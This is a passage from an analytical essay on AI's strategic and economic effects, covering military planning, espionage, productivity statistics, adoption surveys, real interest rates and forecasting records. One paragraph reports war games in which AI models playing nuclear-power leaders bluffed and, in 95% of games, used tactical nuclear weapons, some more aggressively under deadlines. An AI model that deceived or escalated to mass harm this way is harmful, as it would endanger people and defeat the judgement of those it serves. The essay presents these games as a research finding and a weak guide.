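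Matching the best human forecasters would be useful, but forecasts can only get so much better than theirs. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, the best possible forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it happens. A more intelligent model can't improve on that unless it helps produce new information, for example by suggesting whom to ask or where to point a satellite. A country with good spies and an average model could therefore plan better than one with an excellent model and no spies, and a lead in cyber espionage might help a country's planners more than a lead in planning.

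### Military planning

AI can already produce military plans quickly. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, an AI tool suggested ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to suggest three. A general involved said that not all of the AI's suggestions were workable. In a later experiment in the same series, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be viable, compared with 48% of those made by people. This speed matters most in air and missile defence, where minutes count, and much less when an army needs three weeks to move its tanks.

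How much a better plan can achieve depends on the forces that carry it out. In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of combat in which

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

On this view, better planning can't easily make up for having fewer units. If it makes each unit 20% more effective, a force can be about 9% smaller than its enemy and still match it. A force half the enemy's size would need units four times as effective.

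But the same model shows how a clever plan can win. Suppose 100 units face 100 equally good ones. If they all fight at once, neither side has an advantage. If the first side fights the enemy in two groups of 50, one after the other, it destroys both and has about 71 units left. Generals have known this for centuries, so the enemy will try to stay together. Real battles also fit Lanchester's equation only loosely, since soldiers hide, retreat and run out of ammunition.

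An opponent can also make itself unpredictable. In the same volume as Mueller, James Fearon lists randomisation among the ways a country could protect its nuclear forces from a much more intelligent attacker. If a submarine picks one of 20 equally good hiding places at random, an attacker who can search only one has a 5% chance of finding it, however good its planning. To do better, the attacker needs more ships or better sensors, which take years to build.

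War games between AI models are only a weak guide to how they would perform in a real crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. In 95% of the games, at least one of them used a tactical nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline. Using nuclear weapons because a game is about to end is not good planning, and the games don't show that a better model would beat human opponents.

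### Where a lead is worth most

An AI lead is most valuable in a direct contest, where the leader can act quickly, secretly and with few physical resources. The table compares four contests on these points.

| Contest | Time needed to act | Secrecy | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber espionage | Hours to weeks | Often lasts for months | Few |
| Stock trading | Microseconds to days | Methods stay hidden, but trades move prices | Few |
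| Business strategy | Months to years | Ends when the product goes on sale | Staff, stock and factories |
| Conventional war | Days to years | Hard once forces start to move | Troops, weapons and fuel |

Espionage comes closest to having all four features, and its gains can outlast the lead that produced them. A government that reads a rival's negotiating instructions for three months can sign a better treaty, and the treaty stays in force after the rival has secured its computers. A country slightly ahead in cyber operations might also wipe out a rival's much larger lead in AI by stealing the weights of the rival's best model.

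## What economic data and forecasts show so far

Economic statistics can't yet show whether AI will bring modest gains or transform the economy, because the early data would look almost the same in either case. American productivity is growing at its long-run average rate, and most executives see no effect of AI on their own firms. Forecasters have badly underestimated what AI can do, but most correctly expected it to have no large effect on output by now.

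### Why the scenarios still look alike

The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios by Korinek and colleagues all start in mid-2026, with AI taking part in roughly 1.4% of task instances. An instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing a contract. Affected tasks and diffusion then rise along S-shaped curves to the values the model assumes for 2030. Filling in the years between gives the following shares of task instances.

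| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 30% |

With the model's assumed gains per task, AI will have raised total factor productivity by about 0.3% by the start of 2027 in the modest scenario and 0.8% in the extreme one. That difference of half a percent is too small to detect reliably. The September 2026 update to the US national accounts raised the estimated level of productivity in 2025 by about 0.3%, which is roughly as much as AI has added in total so far by the model's estimate.

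The scenarios diverge during 2027, when AI adds almost two percentage points to productivity growth in the extreme scenario, half a point in the substantial one and a tenth of a point in the modest one. Data for that year, much of which will arrive in 2028, should therefore confirm or rule out the extreme scenario, but may not be enough to tell the other two apart.

Korinek and colleagues say that muted effects on jobs could mean either that AI's impact will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun. This is reasonable, but it also means that people who expect the larger change don't have to explain weak data for another year or more.

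### Productivity

The latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), show that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the bureau had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. A revised third-quarter estimate is due on 8 December.

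Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. Growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 while AI use was spreading, though it might have slowed more without AI. The model's estimates imply that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth since 2024, far too little to stand out from these swings.

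Workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower this share, but the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and 1.4% of task instances is too few to explain much of the decline.

### How many firms use AI

The most careful measure of adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks, so each business answers once every 12 weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3% of businesses used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% in late September and early October 2026.

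Older figures aren't comparable because the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, then began asking about any business function, including marketing and accounting. About 12% of companies with at least 250 employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of that jump probably came from the wording, but the later rise to 41% in October did not. The bureau changed the question again on 19 October, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", which could also affect the answers.

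Other surveys give much higher figures. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September. The data apparently come from Ramp, whose customers are not typical firms. The Census survey counts every business equally, whether it is a two-person plumbing company or a bank. Weighting businesses by number of employees puts AI use in late 2025 at 32% rather than 18%.

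The Census trend offers a rough test of the scenarios. The odds that a business uses AI (the number that do divided by the number that don't) rose at an annual rate of about 66% between November 2025 and October 2026. In the model, the odds of people using AI for a task it can help with grow by 26% a year in the modest scenario, 67% in the substantial one and 110% in the extreme one. Adoption so far is therefore closest to the substantial scenario. However, the Census counts firms rather than tasks, so a firm that asks a chatbot one question in two weeks counts as much as one that has automated its accounts department.

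AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI spreads into heavily regulated sectors such as health care. If it stalls there, licensing and liability rules are probably holding back the economic gains. The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same period, faster than in the economy as a whole. But a clinic that uses AI to draft letters counts the same in these figures as one that uses it to diagnose patients, and the rules mostly restrict diagnosis.

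### Jobs and wages

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. Nine in ten said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years, even though 69% of the firms used it. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but averaged only an hour and a half a week. Executives know whether they have laid people off, but few can measure a 1% change in productivity, so some may have missed a small gain.

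The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These forecasts are close to the modest scenario. The American public expects far more. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The executives know more about their own firms, but they answered before most of the advances of 2026.

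Studies that follow individual workers give mixed results. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect with official records of pay and hours. They found average effects close to zero. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. The end of a hiring boom in technology could explain part of the fall, although the researchers tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm. Both studies use data from before the coding agents of 2026, so they may be out of date.

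Differences in pay between occupations should be more informative than average wages. In the model, wages outside office and professional work rise relative to wages inside it by less than 1% by 2030 in the modest scenario, 6% in the substantial one and about 50% in the extreme one. AI Frontiers proposes a similar test: if copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds steady, AI is probably automating only the easy tasks. If pay gaps narrow across many occupations faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably moving into the hard ones. In May 2026, AI Frontiers found no such narrowing.

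### Late gains, hidden gains or no gains

If firms use AI and productivity hardly changes, the gains may be late, the statistics may miss them, or there may be none.

The gains from AI could come late because firms have to reorganise first. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. All the owners had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

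Reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output per employee falls by 5% that year if the other 95 work as before. The redesign is a useful investment, but national accounts mostly don't record this kind of investment as output. If the new system then raises output to 10% above its original level, measured productivity rises by 16% in one year.

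The statistics can also miss gains entirely. GDP mostly leaves out what people do for themselves at home, such as using a chatbot to plan a trip or understand a medical letter. The Stanford estimate of the value American consumers get from chatbots is $172 billion a year, or about 0.6% of GDP. Even half that would be similar to the model's estimate of the total gain from AI at work so far. Firms may also use AI to do a better job at the same price, and official price indices can miss the improvement.

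Employment figures are also a poor guide. Geoffrey Hinton now says his 2016 forecast about radiologists failed partly because faster, cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, according to the Townhall opinion piece *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). If more radiologists each read more scans, AI has raised output without cutting jobs.

To tell these explanations apart, economists could start by counting physical output, such as insurance claims settled or scans read per hour of work. If the counts rise but measured productivity doesn't, the statistics are missing some of the gains. If the counts rise only at firms that have finished reorganising, the gains are delayed and should spread. If the counts don't rise even at firms that reorganised years ago, AI probably isn't raising productivity. Researchers would need to follow the same firms over time, because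 Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use AI more, and simply comparing users with non-users would attribute to AI an advantage those firms already had.

In the Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 93% of AI users said it had helped their business and 74% mentioned efficiency or saved time, but 84% had not changed their workforce. These answers don't show whether AI has raised economic output, because an owner who saves five hours a week and goes home earlier is better off without adding to GDP.

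### What interest rates imply

Asset prices could reveal what investors expect before it happens. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), based on long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders then have to offer savers a higher return. A standard formula for this is

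r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so rates should rise whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that markets expected neither within 30 years.

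Rates are much higher now. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a bond-market report on the German site aktiencheck.de, gives real yields on inflation-protected US government bonds on 23 November 2026 as 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for 30. The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. On 19 November, the Treasury sold ten-year bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at an auction of that maturity since July 2002.

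Only a fairly high probability of fast growth would move a ten-year rate by that much. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth per person will jump from 2% to 10% a year after five years. With γ at 1, the ten-year real rate rises by only about a third of a percentage point, because half of the bond's term comes before the boom could start and the boom will probably not happen. A rise of one point would require a probability of about 30%.

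But The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. Inflation and government deficits mattered more. A fifth of one point corresponds to a probability of about 6%. This figure is very rough, partly because ING was discussing ordinary bonds and a different period.

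The 30-year yield gives little sign that investors expect a lasting boom. Together with the ten-year yield, it implies an average real rate of about 3.4% from 2036 to 2056. With the values used above, that rate would correspond to per-person growth of 2.4% a year, which is about normal.

One objection to the test is that AI can raise rates today without raising growth later. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. The companies borrow because they expect large returns, but they could be wrong. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November that the AI build-out was pushing up demand and inflation, according to a later *US-Anleihen* report. When the central bank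 raises rates to fight inflation, real yields can rise for reasons unrelated to long-run growth. An earlier report in the same series attributes a quarter-point jump over four trading days in November mainly to this.

AI can also push rates down. On 15 October, the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points even though two reports showed higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to worries about AI. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, and frightened investors tend to buy government bonds. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn no more than they would have without AI, so many people would have no reason to borrow against future wealth.

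Investors can also be wrong. The ten-year real yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and the American economy then grew by an average of less than 2% a year over the next decade.

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the net return to capital rises from 6.5% without AI to only 8.3% in the extreme scenario. But they note that the model leaves out the link between growth and saving on which the interest-rate test depends, so it doesn't establish how far interest rates should rise. Adding that link could raise the return a lot.

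The test is more useful for ruling out beliefs about growth than for confirming them. Today's rates are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that explosive growth is near, but they fit almost any view that gives it a small chance.

### The record of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

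| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
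| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but still underestimated AI progress on both benchmarks in the table. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took less than two years.

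Todd's scoring relies heavily on benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, so it isn't neutral. Forecasts about robots or drug approvals might have underestimated progress by less. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for frontier AI by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* builds a sceptical argument around the lack of such effects. People who predicted rapid improvement in AI were correct, but Hanania finds the lack of growth and job losses "even more puzzling" as a result.

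Benchmark scores are a poor guide to GDP because a higher score raises output only if firms adopt the model and reorganise, and if the work it speeds up is a large part of the economy. Revenue is better evidence, since customers pay only for what they find useful or hope will be useful. But revenue of $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Even if every dollar spent on AI created three dollars of value, the total would be about a quarter of 1%.

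AI capability has improved much faster than forecasters expected, while GDP has behaved roughly as they expected. Each gain in capability has therefore produced less output so far than they assumed, or is taking longer to do so. This weakens forecasts that turn benchmark trends directly into economic growth. But the fast progress in capability also weakens the sceptical argument that economic gains will be small because AI won't soon be able to do some kind of work, since predictions of that kind have failed most often.

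### Indicators to watch

The table below gives six indicators. The share of task instances and real interest rates mainly reflect how much value AI creates. The price premium reflects how much of that value a developer captures, and the lag on private tests reflects how quickly rivals copy. Research productivity and withheld models are early signs of a lead that might grow.

No single row separates all three outcomes. A long lag with a small effect on output would mean ordinary market power. A large share of tasks with a shrinking premium would suggest users are getting most of the gains. The row on withheld models may matter most and is the hardest to observe. The task shares for 2030 come from the three scenarios, and the 15% in the research row is the estimated threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The other expected readings are rough judgements.

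| Indicator | Latest reading | Cheap commodity, modest gains | Widely shared large gains | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier price premium | Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol | Small, or gone within weeks | High for new models, but gone within months | High for a year or more, or no price because the best model isn't for sale |
| Open-weight lag on private tests | 8–10 months | Under a year, steady or shrinking | Under a year, steady or shrinking | Over a year and growing |
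| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | About 9%, very uncertain | Well below 15% | Possibly above 15%, but rivals soon learn the methods | Above 15%, with the leader keeping its methods secret |
| Share of task instances done with AI | About 1.4% | About 4% by 2030 | 12–30% by 2030 | High for the leader and those it supplies, much lower elsewhere |
| Ten-year real interest rate | 2.8% | Falls back when the building boom ends | Rises by several points in many countries | Unclear: expected growth pushes it up, but fear could push it down |
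| Laboratories withholding their best models | About three months from first staff use of Mythos Preview to public release of a comparable model | Rare, since an unsold model earns nothing | Weeks or months, mainly for safety | A year or more, while the laboratory uses the model for its own research |
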